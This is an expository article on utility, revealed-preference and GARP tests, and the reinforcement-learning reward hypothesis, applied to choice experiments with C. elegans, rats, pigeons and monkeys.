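# Utility and rational-agent models applied to animals and to artificial agents

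## What it means to say that an animal or a machine maximises utility

A utility function assigns each option a number so that the chooser always takes the available option with the highest number. Economists developed the idea to describe consumers. Biologists later applied it to animals choosing food, mates and nest sites, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use a closely related idea to train machines that learn from reward. These applications have been productive, but the term is often used loosely. "The bird maximises utility" may be a compact description of what the bird picks, or a claim about what goes on in its brain. Some readers will take it as a claim about how many chicks the bird will raise. Evidence for one of these claims is usually not evidence for the others.

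### From a ranking to a number

If a starling always picks a mealworm over a seed, an observer can assign 2 to the mealworm and 1 to the seed, and the rule "take the higher number" will reproduce the bird's choices. If the bird also picks a cricket over a seed but a mealworm over a cricket, the observer can assign 3 to the mealworm, 2 to the cricket and 1 to the seed. A ranking inferred in this way, from what the bird took and the available items it left, is a revealed preference, and assigning the numbers is all it takes to turn the ranking into a utility function. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes the function as a mathematical tool for representing choice of the preferred item, and notes that economists do not interpret the maximising literally.

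Only the order of the numbers matters. The values 100, 2 and −7 describe the starling just as well as 3, 2 and 1, so they don't mean that the bird likes mealworms fifty times as much as crickets. Economists call this kind of utility function ordinal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such a function exists for a finite set of options exactly when the ranking is complete (of any two options, the chooser ranks one at least as high as the other) and transitive (a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Completeness is easy to assume for an animal, because it will normally take one thing or the other and researchers have only its choices to go on. Completeness is more doubtful if a preference is a considered judgement. Someone might have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people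 to reach the age of sixty.

### Expected utility

Ranking outcomes is enough for choices among certain outcomes but not among gambles, and most of an animal's options are gambles. Suppose one patch of ground gives the starling a food numbered 2 or a food numbered 4, with equal chances, and another gives a food numbered 0 or a food numbered 5, also with equal chances. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which seems to favour the first patch. But ordinal numbers show only the order of preference, so the 5 could be replaced by a 10, and the averages would then be 3 and 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these figures to show that an average of ordinal numbers has no meaning.

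Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure how far apart options are in utility. Suppose a starling prefers mealworms to crickets and crickets to seeds. An experimenter assigns the seed a utility of 0 and the mealworm 1, then offers the bird a choice between a certain cricket and a lottery that yields a mealworm with probability p and a seed otherwise. The experimenter adjusts p until the bird is indifferent. If that happens at p = 3/4, the cricket's utility is 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. With the seed at 1 and the mealworm at 5, the cricket would get 4, and the step from seed to cricket would still be three times the step from cricket to mealworm. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the scale can't be used to compare how much two starlings like mealworms.

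The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser can be described as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences among gambles are complete and transitive and also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means that some mixture of the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that a chooser who prefers B to A also prefers "B with probability p, otherwise C" to "A with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is.

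In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described one way that people break independence. Many prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so no assignment of utilities fits both choices.

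The kind of data therefore limits the kind of claim. Records of which food an animal takes, or of how it splits a budget between two goods, support an ordinal function at most. For budget data, the relevant consistency condition is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Any statement about how much more the animal prefers something requires choices among gambles or some further assumption. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, describes the gambling method for monkeys, in which the experimenter adjusts a safe reward until the monkey is indifferent between it and an even chance of two other amounts. Choice frequencies are a poor substitute for this method. If a bird takes the mealworm over the cricket in 95 trials out of 100, we cannot conclude that it values the mealworm nineteen times as much, because the percentage also depends on how noisy the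 bird's choices are.

### Consistency conditions

Researchers cannot see a scale of value, so they look for behaviour that a stable one would produce. One example is transitivity, which *Rational Choice Behavior* (Bateson, 2010) illustrates with someone who prefers a cherry to a pear and a pear to an apple, and so should prefer the cherry to the apple. Someone whose preferences run in a circle can be exploited. In Glimcher's (2022) example, a person who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples will pay a cent to swap a pear for an orange, another cent to swap the orange for an apple, and a third to get the pear back.

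Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third option not change the preference between the original two. Despite its name, it is a different condition from independence for gambles. Animals rarely choose the same thing every time, so biologists often state the condition in proportions. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the strict version, the constant-ratio rule. Suppose a bird chooses A in 60 of 100 trials and B in 40. An experimenter then adds C, an inferior option. If the bird now chooses A 45 times, B 30 times and C 25 times, the rule holds because the ratio of A to B is still 3 to 2. Counts of 55, 20 and 25 would violate the rule because the ratio would change to 11 to 4.

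Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires only that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Counts of 55, 20 and 25 satisfy it because neither A nor B has gained, while counts of 70, 10 and 20 violate it because A has risen from 60 to 70. A decoy is an inferior option that an experimenter adds to see whether it shifts preference between the others.

Glimcher distinguishes structured inconsistency from random inconsistency, which arises when subjective value varies from moment to moment. Random variation can violate the constant-ratio rule, because an added option C that closely resembles B will take most of its choices from B. But it cannot violate regularity if the values vary in the same way whatever options are available, since adding an option never moves an existing one into first place on a given trial. A violation of regularity is therefore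 much stronger evidence against a fixed scale of value than a violation of the constant-ratio rule.

Testing whether choices are consistent assumes that the chooser's state stays the same between them. Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences form a cycle, but nobody would call them inconsistent, because the diner's state has changed. The same problem arises when an animal gets fuller with every trial of an experiment.

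### Three senses of "rational"

Economists call a chooser rational when its choices are consistent in these ways, which is not what most people mean by the word. In 2006 the zoologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three senses. Psychological rationality means reasoning well, economic rationality means choosing consistently, and biological rationality means choosing what promotes fitness, the expected contribution to later generations. Katzen, Chung and colleagues adopt the distinction in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (2023) and hold that none of the three requires any other.

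A starling that follows the fixed rule "take whatever yields most energy per second" chooses consistently without needing to reason. A chooser can also reason and still be inconsistent, as in an example that Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, adapt from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. A shopper who likes a best, then b, then c has a long catalogue and little time, so the shopper looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. If the catalogue opens with c and closes with b, the shopper buys b, although a is somewhere inside. If the same goods are reordered so that a comes first and c last, the shopper buys a, although b is inside. The first choice implies a preference for b over a and the second implies the reverse, yet the shortcut may be sensible when searching takes time or effort.

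Choices that increase an animal's fitness are also not always consistent. Animals that occasionally try a poorer food source to check whether it has improved can benefit, even though their choices look intransitive. Consistency can even reduce fitness. Berg and Gigerenzer cite Kacelnik's example of the female ruff, a wading bird, which is worse off when her choices obey the constant-ratio rule. Reasoning need not increase fitness either, since a person may think carefully and decide against having children. Behaviour can also increase fitness without reasoning, as when a plant turns towards the light.

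Kacelnik and his co-authors define biological rationality as *consistent* fitness maximisation. Berg and Gigerenzer point out that anything biologically rational in this sense is also economically rational, with fitness as the utility. The sampling animal then looks intransitive only because the observer has listed its options as "rich patch" and "poor patch". If the observer lists the poor patch as "some food plus some information", the conflict may disappear. So biological rationality is independent of economic rationality only relative to an experimenter's description of the options. But redescription can make almost any pattern of fruit-eating consistent, for instance by labelling each apple with the day of the week. This is the root of the complaint that some utility function fits any behaviour.

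### As-if maximisation and mechanism

An animal or machine maximises utility in the as-if sense when a utility function correctly describes its behaviour, whether or not anything inside it computes utility. Imagine two robots that collect food. One stores a number for each food and takes the available food with the largest number. The other follows a fixed list, taking a mealworm if there is one, otherwise a cricket, otherwise a seed. They make identical choices, and a utility function that assigns 3 to mealworms, 2 to crickets and 1 to seeds describes both correctly. An engineer could tell them apart only by opening them up or interfering with them. For example, raising the stored number for seeds to 4 would make the first robot choose seeds whenever they are available, but the second robot has no stored number to raise.

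The same ambiguity arises in real nervous systems. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (2025) observes that an animal deciding whether to go after a piece of food might compare the rate of reward from that pursuit with the rate it gets from the world as a whole, without ever calculating the food's value. A researcher can still convert the result into an equivalent immediate reward, the amount the animal would treat as equal to the pursuit. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* (2021) proposes that several valuation systems in the brain compete for control, with weights that keep changing. The animal may sometimes appear to maximise a single utility function, though on this account its brain contains no such function.

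Economists disagree about how much this matters. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use "behaviourism" for the view that preferences are only a way of redescribing behaviour, and "mentalism" for the view that they are real phenomena, on a par with electrons. They defend mentalism. A behaviourist can accept that both robots are utility maximisers and ask nothing further, while a mentalist will also want to know which of the two a given machine is.

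### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns from the consequences of what it does. At each step the program, or agent, finds itself in a state (the situation it faces), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that it uses to adjust its behaviour. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability. The value of a state or action is the total future reward to expect from it, with later reward counting for less:

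value = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 at once and nothing afterwards, while another brings nothing for two steps and then a reward of 2. The delayed reward is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 if γ is 0.9, which makes waiting the better choice, but only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 if γ is 0.5, in which case the immediate reward is better.

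Other fields use these words differently. Neuroscientists such as Schultz use "reward" for the food or drink itself. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists put most of their effort into inferring an objective, typically utility, from observed behaviour, whereas researchers in reinforcement learning usually take the objective, reward, as given and look for a policy that does well by it.

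The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what this assumes, starting from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If those preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, every history h has a utility u(h), and the reward for a step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility. This reward may depend on everything that went before. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the same preferences only if a fifth condition holds: the utility of a step t followed by a history h must equal r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount that may vary with the step.

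A starling with ordinary preferences can break that condition. Suppose a mealworm and a drink are each worth 1 on their own, but after one mealworm a second is worth only 0.2, while a drink is still worth 1. The discount that follows eating a mealworm would then have to be both 0.2 and 1. The example no longer breaks the condition if the bird's fullness counts as part of what it observes. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly finds that a plain sum of rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity condition. Otherwise, the agent also needs a multiplier on future reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a reward function cannot encode a goal that involves incomparable outcomes, which the agent does not rank, or incommensurable ones, which have no rate of exchange.

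### Fitness, reward and utility side by side

| Quantity | What it is | What determines it | How a researcher finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Expected contribution to later generations | The organism and its environment | Measuring survival and reproduction |
| Reward | The number a learning system receives after an action | A designer, or mechanisms that evolved | Reading the program, or inference from behaviour and brain activity |
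| Value | Expected future reward, discounted | Reward, policy and environment together | Calculation, or estimation from experience |
| Utility | A number that represents a preference | The chooser's preferences | Inference from choices |

An animal cannot use fitness directly to guide its choices. As Bateson notes, a hummingbird's choice of flower has no detectable effect on its fitness in time to guide the next choice. Biologists therefore assume that selection has favoured proxies for fitness, such as the net rate of energy intake for many foragers, the chance of surviving the night for a small bird in winter, and the ratio of energy gained to energy spent for a worker bee. The environment does not assign value even to food and water, as *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) points out. Mechanisms inside the animal, which presumably evolved, determine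 how rewarding they are. In a machine, a designer often decides what counts as reward, so Bowling and colleagues treat the designer's goals separately from the agent's.

Schultz writes that survival and selection require organisms to maximise reward. For eating and drinking that is a reasonable approximation. But selection need not favour animals whose preferences simply coincide with their own fitness, as a small model of Alger's shows. Two individuals fish the same lake. One who puts in effort x while the other puts in effort y has fitness (10 − y/2)x − x². If both care only about their own fitness, each settles on an effort of 4 and has a fitness of 16. If one of them is replaced by a spiteful individual, whose utility is its own fitness minus half the other's, the spiteful one fishes harder, at about 4.52. The fitness maximiser cuts back to about 3.87, because effort now yields less.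 The spiteful individual then has a fitness of about 16.02 and the fitness maximiser about 15, so a few spiteful mutants would spread through a population of fitness maximisers.

The result depends on the two being able to observe each other's preferences, an assumption that will often be false. Even so, it shows that we can't infer that selection favours creatures that want fitness just because it favours fitness. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) makes the broader point that a history of selection for inclusive fitness, which also counts the offspring of relatives, does not guarantee that an animal will behave as a consistent utility maximiser.

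## Testing whether choices fit a utility function

Choices between single items can show that an animal's preferences are circular, but not how much of one item it would trade for another. A bird that takes an apple over an orange might still give up the apple for three oranges. Economists study these trade-offs with budgets, which are the sets of bundles a chooser can afford at given prices. An experimenter changes the prices and checks whether the purchases are still consistent, which means that they satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). In 2023 Katzen and colleagues reported that the choices of a nematode worm with 302 neurons satisfy GARP. GARP is easier to satisfy than it sounds, so this result does not necessarily mean that worms are subtle choosers.

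### Budgets, prices and GARP

Suppose apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2, and a chooser with a budget of 8 buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. The prices then swap, and the chooser spends another 8 on 3 apples and 2 oranges. At the first prices, 3 apples and 2 oranges would have cost only 7, so the chooser could have bought that bundle and a fourth apple. If more fruit is better than less, the first purchase implies that the chooser prefers 2 apples and 3 oranges to 3 apples and 2 oranges. The second purchase implies the opposite, because 2 apples and 3 oranges would have cost only 7 at the second prices. No utility function that increases with each fruit can fit both purchases, so they violate GARP.

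The general rule, GARP, extends this reasoning to chains. Choosing a bundle reveals a preference for it over every bundle that would have cost no more at the time, and a strict preference over every bundle that would have cost less. If a chooser's purchases reveal a preference for x over y and for y over z, GARP forbids any purchase that reveals a strict preference for z over x. The same applies to longer chains. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* gives the definition in symbols. With only two goods, checking pairs of purchases is enough, because a longer cycle can occur only if some pair already conflicts directly.

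The test depends on the assumption that more is better, because without it a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any purchases. Two budgets also cannot expose an inconsistency unless their budget lines cross, meaning that each budget allows some bundles that the other does not (Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck, 2021, *Making sense of monkey business*).

### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

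The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function that increases with each good fits a finite set of budget choices if and only if the choices satisfy GARP. The function can always be chosen to be continuous and concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less utility.

A consistent chooser shows how one can build such a function. Suppose the chooser had taken 6 apples and 1 orange at the first prices, and 1 apple and 6 oranges at the second. Either bundle would have cost 13 at the other prices, which is out of reach, so the purchases cannot conflict. This function fits them:

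u = the smaller of (apples + 2 × oranges) and (2 × apples + oranges)

On the first budget, apples + 2 × oranges cannot exceed 8, so neither can u, and the bundle of 6 apples and 1 orange reaches 8. The same argument works for the second budget with the other sum. Afriat's general construction also takes the smallest of several such sums, one for each budget. Many other functions would fit the two purchases equally well, so passing the test shows that a suitable function exists but does little to narrow down which one it is.

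A single inconsistency is enough to fail GARP, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly a chooser fails. To compute his efficiency index, we multiply every budget by the same factor when working out what else the chooser could have afforded, and find the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear. In the first example that factor is 7/8. The chooser then has 7 to spend and the alternative costs exactly 7, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference any longer. An index of 7/8 means, loosely, that the chooser wasted up to an eighth of its money. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. Researchers have used the index on children and on patients with frontal-lobe damage, and they now run GARP tests on language models too.

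Whether 7/8 is a good score depends on how a chooser with no preferences would do on the same budgets. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* simulated 25,000 choosers who picked at random from each budget line, and their average score was only 0.60. The two fruit budgets are a much easier test. A chooser who spends a random fraction on each fruit violates GARP only by spending less than a third of the budget on apples when apples are cheap, and less than a third on oranges when oranges are cheap. Each has a probability of 1/3, so both happen together one time in nine, and random choice passes the other eight times. The test therefore has low statistical power, meaning that it rarely detects a chooser who should fail.

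### A worm between two streams

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long that eats bacteria. Katzen and colleagues offered it two species, *Comamonas* and *Bacillus simplex*. Worms grow somewhat faster on *Comamonas*, which makes it the better food. They clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid, one carrying each species. The worm's head stayed free and swept from one stream to the other while electrodes recorded the contractions of its throat.

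Each contraction swallows roughly the same volume of liquid, so the experimenters treated contractions as money. Doubling the density of bacteria in a stream halves the number of contractions a worm needs per bacterium, which halves the price of that food. A worm with its head in one stream cannot feed from the other, so each contraction goes to only one food. Some worms pumped much more than others, so Katzen and colleagues analysed the fraction of contractions each worm made in each food, which gives every worm a total budget of 1. A worm that makes a fraction f of its contractions in the better food, at density D, consumes f × D of that food and (1 − f) × d of the poorer food, at density d.

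Before the test, about half the worms had spent 18 to 24 hours on a plate with patches of both foods, while the rest had lived on the standard laboratory diet of *E. coli*. After an hour or two without food, each worm spent 12 minutes between the streams, which was short enough to limit the effects of fullness. The experiment used 203 worms and seven pairs of densities, with 6 to 28 worms from each group tested at each pair.

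The worms responded to both the quality and the density of the food. At equal densities they made most of their contractions in the better food, and this preference was stronger in the group that already knew the two foods. When the better food was dilute enough, both groups made most of their contractions in the poorer one. Katzen and colleagues then checked the average choices at the seven pairs of densities against GARP. Neither group showed a violation, although worms choosing between pairs of odours in earlier experiments had been intransitive fairly often. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the lack of violations, since a hundred million simulated data sets with the same error produced none either.

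The averages also fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

U = (βH^ρ + (1 − β)M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

H and M are the amounts of the better and the poorer food, β is the weight on the better food, and ρ measures how easily one food replaces the other. If ρ is 1, the foods swap at a fixed rate, and a maximiser usually eats only the one that gives more utility under the available trade-off. A lower ρ makes mixtures more attractive. If β and ρ are both ½, 4 units of one food alone have a utility of 1, while 2 units of each have a utility of 2. The worms nearly always ate some of both foods, so a ρ of 1 did not fit their choices. Experience with the foods raised both β and ρ.

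### How hard the worm's test was

Katzen and colleagues report that a chooser picking at random would pass their seven-budget test 87% of the time. Two of the seven budget lines lie close together near one axis, and so few lines give a random chooser few chances to make inconsistent choices. They therefore turned to a set of eleven budgets that economists had earlier used with children, which a random chooser would pass only 6% of the time.

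Katzen and colleagues fitted a curve to worms' responses and used it to predict choices on those eleven budgets, without testing any worms on them. The predicted choices contained no GARP violations, and when the researchers added noise, they put the chance of a pass at 98% or more. This is weaker support than it appears. The fitted curve rises steadily as the better food gets relatively cheaper, and they prove in the same paper that any such curve must satisfy GARP on every set of two-good budgets, so the calculation could hardly have come out otherwise. Its value as evidence depends entirely on whether real worms would follow the curve on untested budgets.

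The test is also limited because each worm faced only one budget, so no worm could contradict itself. The test therefore applies to group averages, which can be consistent even when individuals are not. For example, one of the two fruit buyers takes 2 apples and 3 oranges at the first prices and 3 apples and 2 oranges at the second, which violates GARP. The other takes 6 apples and 1 orange, then 1 apple and 6 oranges, which satisfies it. Their average purchases are 4 apples and 2 oranges at the first prices and 2 apples and 4 oranges at the second. Either average would have cost 10 at the other prices, so the averages satisfy GARP.

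A large crowd of random choosers would produce the same averages, since on average they would spend half the budget on each fruit. The 87% and 6% figures come from simulations that draw one random fraction for each budget, and the average of a dozen or more random worms would pass more often. The worms' averages shifted with price, so they were clearly not choosing at random, but GARP adds little to that evidence.

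Conversely, combined purchases can break the rules even if every individual obeys them, as Kagel and Battalio (1980) stress in *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*. They conclude that, without strong extra assumptions, combined data can neither confirm nor refute a theory about individuals.

### Why a graded reflex is enough

The proof about rising curves is perhaps the most useful part of the worm paper, because it shows how few conditions a chooser must meet to pass the test. Suppose the fraction of contractions that a worm makes in the better food depends only on the ratio of the two densities, and never falls when the better food becomes relatively denser. Suppose also that the lines of two budgets, A and B, cross, and that the better food is relatively denser in B.

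1. Since the lines cross, a worm that spent everything on the better food would get more of it under B than under A. A worm that spent everything on the poorer food would get more of that under A.
2. The better food is relatively cheaper in B, so the worm spends at least as large a fraction on it there.
3. An equal or larger fraction, at a higher density, gives the worm at least as much of the better food under B as under A.
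4. For the two choices to conflict, each chosen bundle must be affordable under the other budget. The choice from A would have to lie where line A runs inside line B, which is on the side of the crossing with more of the better food. The choice from B would have to lie on the side with less of it.
5. The worm would then be eating less of the better food under B than under A, which contradicts step 3.

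With two goods, ruling out direct conflicts also rules out longer cycles, so GARP holds. The condition excludes behavior like that of the inconsistent fruit buyer, which spent a quarter of its money on apples when they were cheap and three quarters when they were expensive.

A steadily rising response is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. For example, someone who wants equal numbers of left and right shoes is consistent, yet spends a smaller share on left shoes when they get cheaper. Katzen and colleagues also show data from a human participant who passed the eleven-budget test even though their response curve goes up and down.

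The worm's shortcut is how it positions its head. Its throat contracts at about the same rate in both foods, so the fraction it "spends" on each is the fraction of time its head is there. *C. elegans* steers towards food by bending its head further to the side where the smell or taste is stronger. This kind of response satisfies GARP as long as it is graded in the right direction, so the worm doesn't have to compare bundles or store a utility for either food.

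The good fit of the CES function looks less impressive in this light. A little algebra shows that a chooser who maximises a CES function divides its spending so that

f / (1 − f) = (β / (1 − β))^(1/(1 − ρ)) × R^(ρ/(1 − ρ))

where f is the fraction spent on the better food and R is the density of the better food divided by that of the poorer one. For any ρ between 0 and 1, this is exactly the S-shaped curve that Katzen and colleagues fitted to the worms' raw responses. If β and ρ are both ½, it reduces to f / (1 − f) = R, which describes a worm that simply divides its time between the streams in proportion to their densities. Such a worm is a perfect CES maximiser. So once the S-shaped curve fits, a CES function has to fit as well, and its popularity in models of human shoppers is no additional evidence that worms and shoppers have anything in common.

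### What the reviewers objected to

The journal eLife published the reviewers' reports on the worm study together with the replies. One reviewer suspected that the worms were not trading off two goods. Both bacteria might give off the same attractive odour, with the better food giving off more of it, and the worms might follow the concentration. The experiment would then have offered them a stronger and a weaker source of the same thing instead of two different goods.

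Katzen and colleagues answered with a chemical analysis and a feeding experiment. The two species release different blends of compounds, and the poorer food releases more of the known attractants. In the feeding experiment, worms pumped more slowly in food they had not grown up on, but pumped equally fast in the two foods when each was familiar. If the foods differed only in the strength of one smell, the equal rates would suggest equal strength, and neither food could then seem unfamiliar. The reviewer accepted this as suggestive but still thought the single-odour account possible. The reviewer had also noted that a worm following a single odour would choose consistently too, so testing choices against GARP cannot show whether the worm tells the foods apart.

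The reviewer also complained that the worms had no fixed budget and could not know how long the experiment would last. Katzen and colleagues replied that a budget's only purpose is to ensure that more of one good means less of the other, and the two streams do that. Human participants in such experiments need not know about the budget either. This seems right, but because the analysis uses fractions, every worm exhausts its budget by definition, so the study cannot test whether a worm leaves some of it unspent.

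Another reviewer objected that people in GARP experiments choose a bundle once, whereas a worm makes a long series of small decisions over 12 minutes. The reply uses the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 definition of consumption as the amount bought per unit of time. Economists look at what is in a shopper's trolley at the end of the trip, regardless of the order in which things went in. This is a fair defence of the method, but if a worm's preferences change during the 12 minutes, its total is an average over several sets of preferences, so the problem of averages recurs within a single animal.

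The same reviewer asked what the worms were maximising. Katzen and colleagues could mainly rule out answers. A worm maximising its intake of the better food would have eaten only that food. A worm maximising its total intake of bacteria would have fed only in the denser stream. A worm maximising its growth would almost always have done the same, because the two foods differ so little in the growth they support. The worms fed in both streams. They may benefit from a mixed diet, or from checking the other stream in case something better turns up. They may also be unable to keep their heads still, although the experienced worms fed almost entirely on one side when the better food was ten times as dense.

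The reviewer saw not knowing what the utility consists of as a basic weakness, since equations developed for one phenomenon can describe another that works quite differently. Katzen and colleagues replied that they had used GARP only as a litmus test and drew no conclusion from it about mechanism. They did remove "exactly" from the title, which had originally claimed that the worm chooses "exactly as if" maximising utility. The claim holds on that limited reading, but it is a small claim because many simple mechanisms would also produce choices that satisfy GARP.

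### Looking for utility in a neuron

If the worm did store a utility, the sensory neuron AWC would be a reasonable place to look first. It responds to food odours, and artificially activating it cuts head bends short, which is the kind of control the choice requires. Katzen and colleagues recorded its activity while switching between the two foods every two seconds, at each of the seven pairs of densities.

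AWC became active whenever the food changed from the better one to the poorer one. Its response was largest when the two foods were about equally dense and smaller when either was much denser. The response did not correlate with the utilities from the fitted CES function, with how strongly the worms preferred the better food, or with many other measures of value. Katzen and colleagues suggest that AWC signals changes in food quality, which are hardest to detect when the foods are similar in density.

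This is only weak evidence that the worm has no internal utility signal. AWC is one of twelve pairs of neurons that respond to food, and the worms were not eating during the recordings. One reviewer thought the plot for experienced worms showed signs of a link with preference, but the correlation, based on seven points, was far from statistically significant. Katzen and colleagues propose that several sensory neurons together adjust the head's movements, some cutting bends short and others extending them. If their combined effect rises steadily with the relative density of the better food, the worm will satisfy GARP even though no single neuron tracks value.

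### Rats and pigeons on a budget

Economists had been giving animals budgets for nearly fifty years before the worm study. Kagel, Battalio and Green, whose book *Economic Choice Theory* (1995) sums up much of this work, turned to rats and pigeons because government statistics rarely contain the observations needed to test theories of individual choice. The animals typically pressed a lever or pecked a key for food or drink, so the experimenters could set the price of a portion by changing the number of presses or pecks it required.

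Kagel and Battalio describe an experiment that tested four pigeons on the trade-off between food and rest. Suppose a pigeon pecks 4,000 times a day at a wage of one portion per 40 pecks and so earns 100 portions. The experimenters then give it 50 free portions a day and halve the wage to one portion per 80 pecks, so 4,000 pecks still gives it a total of 100 portions. If it now pecks 4,800 times, it gets 110 portions. This would be inconsistent with its earlier choice, because it could have had 120 portions for 4,800 pecks under the old wage and turned that down. Working less would not be inconsistent, because 3,200 pecks would now leave it with 90 portions instead of 80. The real experiment used this design with the birds' own figures, and all four pigeons worked less.

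Each pigeon was compared with itself, so this is better evidence about individuals than the worm study. But the test used few budgets, and a bird that simply pecked less whenever the wage fell would pass it. Further tests starting from other wages mostly gave the same result, except at the highest wage, where the birds' behaviour was either unstable or drifting. Kagel and Battalio could not easily tell which, because each measurement in that range took more than three months.

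Preferences can change during a long experiment. One rat chose between root beer and Tom Collins mix while the experimenters changed the price of root beer and then restored it. The rat's consumption shifted with the price but did not fully return to its original level. GARP allows two different choices from the same budget, since the rat could be indifferent between them, but Kagel and Battalio suspected that habits formed while the price was different had persisted.

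A more serious failure involved food and water. Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975), in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, found that animals generally bought more of a good when it became cheaper. But when the relative price of food and water changed sharply, rats left part of their allowance unspent even though they were hungry and thirsty, and they lost a good deal of weight. Standard consumer theory cannot explain this behaviour, which violates GARP's assumption that more is better.

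In later experiments, reported in *Demand curves for animal consumers*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues found that essential goods were complements for their animals. When the price of one rose, the animals bought less of the other as well. They therefore spent less on the other good and, if they used up their budget, a larger share on the one whose price had risen. This is the reverse of the worm's steadily rising response, so an animal that behaves this way and is still consistent must achieve that consistency by some other means. Essential goods are therefore a more demanding test than two similar foods, and they are also the goods with which the rats' behaviour broke down.

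These studies also involve some averaging, but over one animal's repeated choices rather than over many animals. Allen and colleagues show that this can change whether the choices appear consistent. They reanalysed a 2006 experiment in which three capuchin monkeys traded tokens for slices of apple and either grapes or cubes of gelatine. In one condition a token bought one piece of either food, and in the other it bought two slices of apple or one piece of the alternative. When the choices were analysed one at a time, those of two monkeys contained contradictions, but each monkey's average choices were consistent.

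Two explanations fit those averages, and the data could not distinguish between them. A monkey may have a stable preference for a certain mix and vary its individual choices around it, or its preferences may change from one choice to the next. Experiments on people usually take a single choice from each budget, so they do not average out this variation. Comparisons that find animals consistent and humans inconsistent may therefore be comparing animals' average choices with humans' individual ones.

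### Monkeys and juice

*Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility* (Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz, 2017) reports a different approach that doesn't use budgets. Two rhesus monkeys chose on a touchscreen between bundles of two drinks, with bars showing the amount of each. One bundle stayed fixed. In the other, the experimenters set the amount of one drink and varied the amount of the other until the monkey chose the two bundles equally often. Repeating this for different amounts traced an indifference curve, a line of bundles that the monkey ranks equally. Along one curve, a monkey gave up about 0.2 millilitres of blackcurrant juice for an extra 0.1 millilitres of grape juice, so it valued grape juice roughly twice as much.

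Indifference curves cannot cross if a utility function fits the choices, and the monkeys' curves did not cross. The experimenters also used the curves to predict choices they had not yet measured. Across 228 new indifference points, the average error was 0.02 millilitres on known curves and 0.04 millilitres on curves left out of the calculation. This was a much harder test than the worms faced, because each monkey made a great many choices and a wrong prediction would have shown up.

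Transitivity held well but not perfectly. When a monkey usually chose c over b and b over a, it chose a over c in at most 13% of trials on average in any test. In most cases, these reversals were no more frequent than those in direct comparisons of neighbouring bundles. Adding more bundles to the choice did not change the ranking. These results depend on counting a bundle as preferred if the monkey chooses it more than half the time. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues say they were testing a version of the theory that allows for noise, not the classical version, which a single reversal can refute.

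The experiments also show that "more is better" does not always hold. After drinking 100 to 175 millilitres of grape juice, the monkeys would give up less blackcurrant juice for more grape juice. They accepted bundles with more lemon juice, yoghurt or salt water only if they also got more blackcurrant juice. A utility function can describe these preferences, but it does not increase with the amount of every liquid, so a GARP test that treated salt water as a good could wrongly classify a consistent monkey as inconsistent.

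Schultz's group then tested the conditions for expected utility. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021) found that monkeys choosing among gambles satisfied continuity. They complied less well with independence. In *Risky choice* (2022), three monkeys made thousands of choices between gambles. They rarely reversed a preference when the experimenters changed both gambles in a way that should not matter under independence, but how often they chose each gamble shifted substantially. A model in which the monkeys weight probabilities unevenly fitted better than expected utility did. So a utility function for amounts of juice may describe a monkey well even though expected utility does not describe its risky choices with full accuracy.

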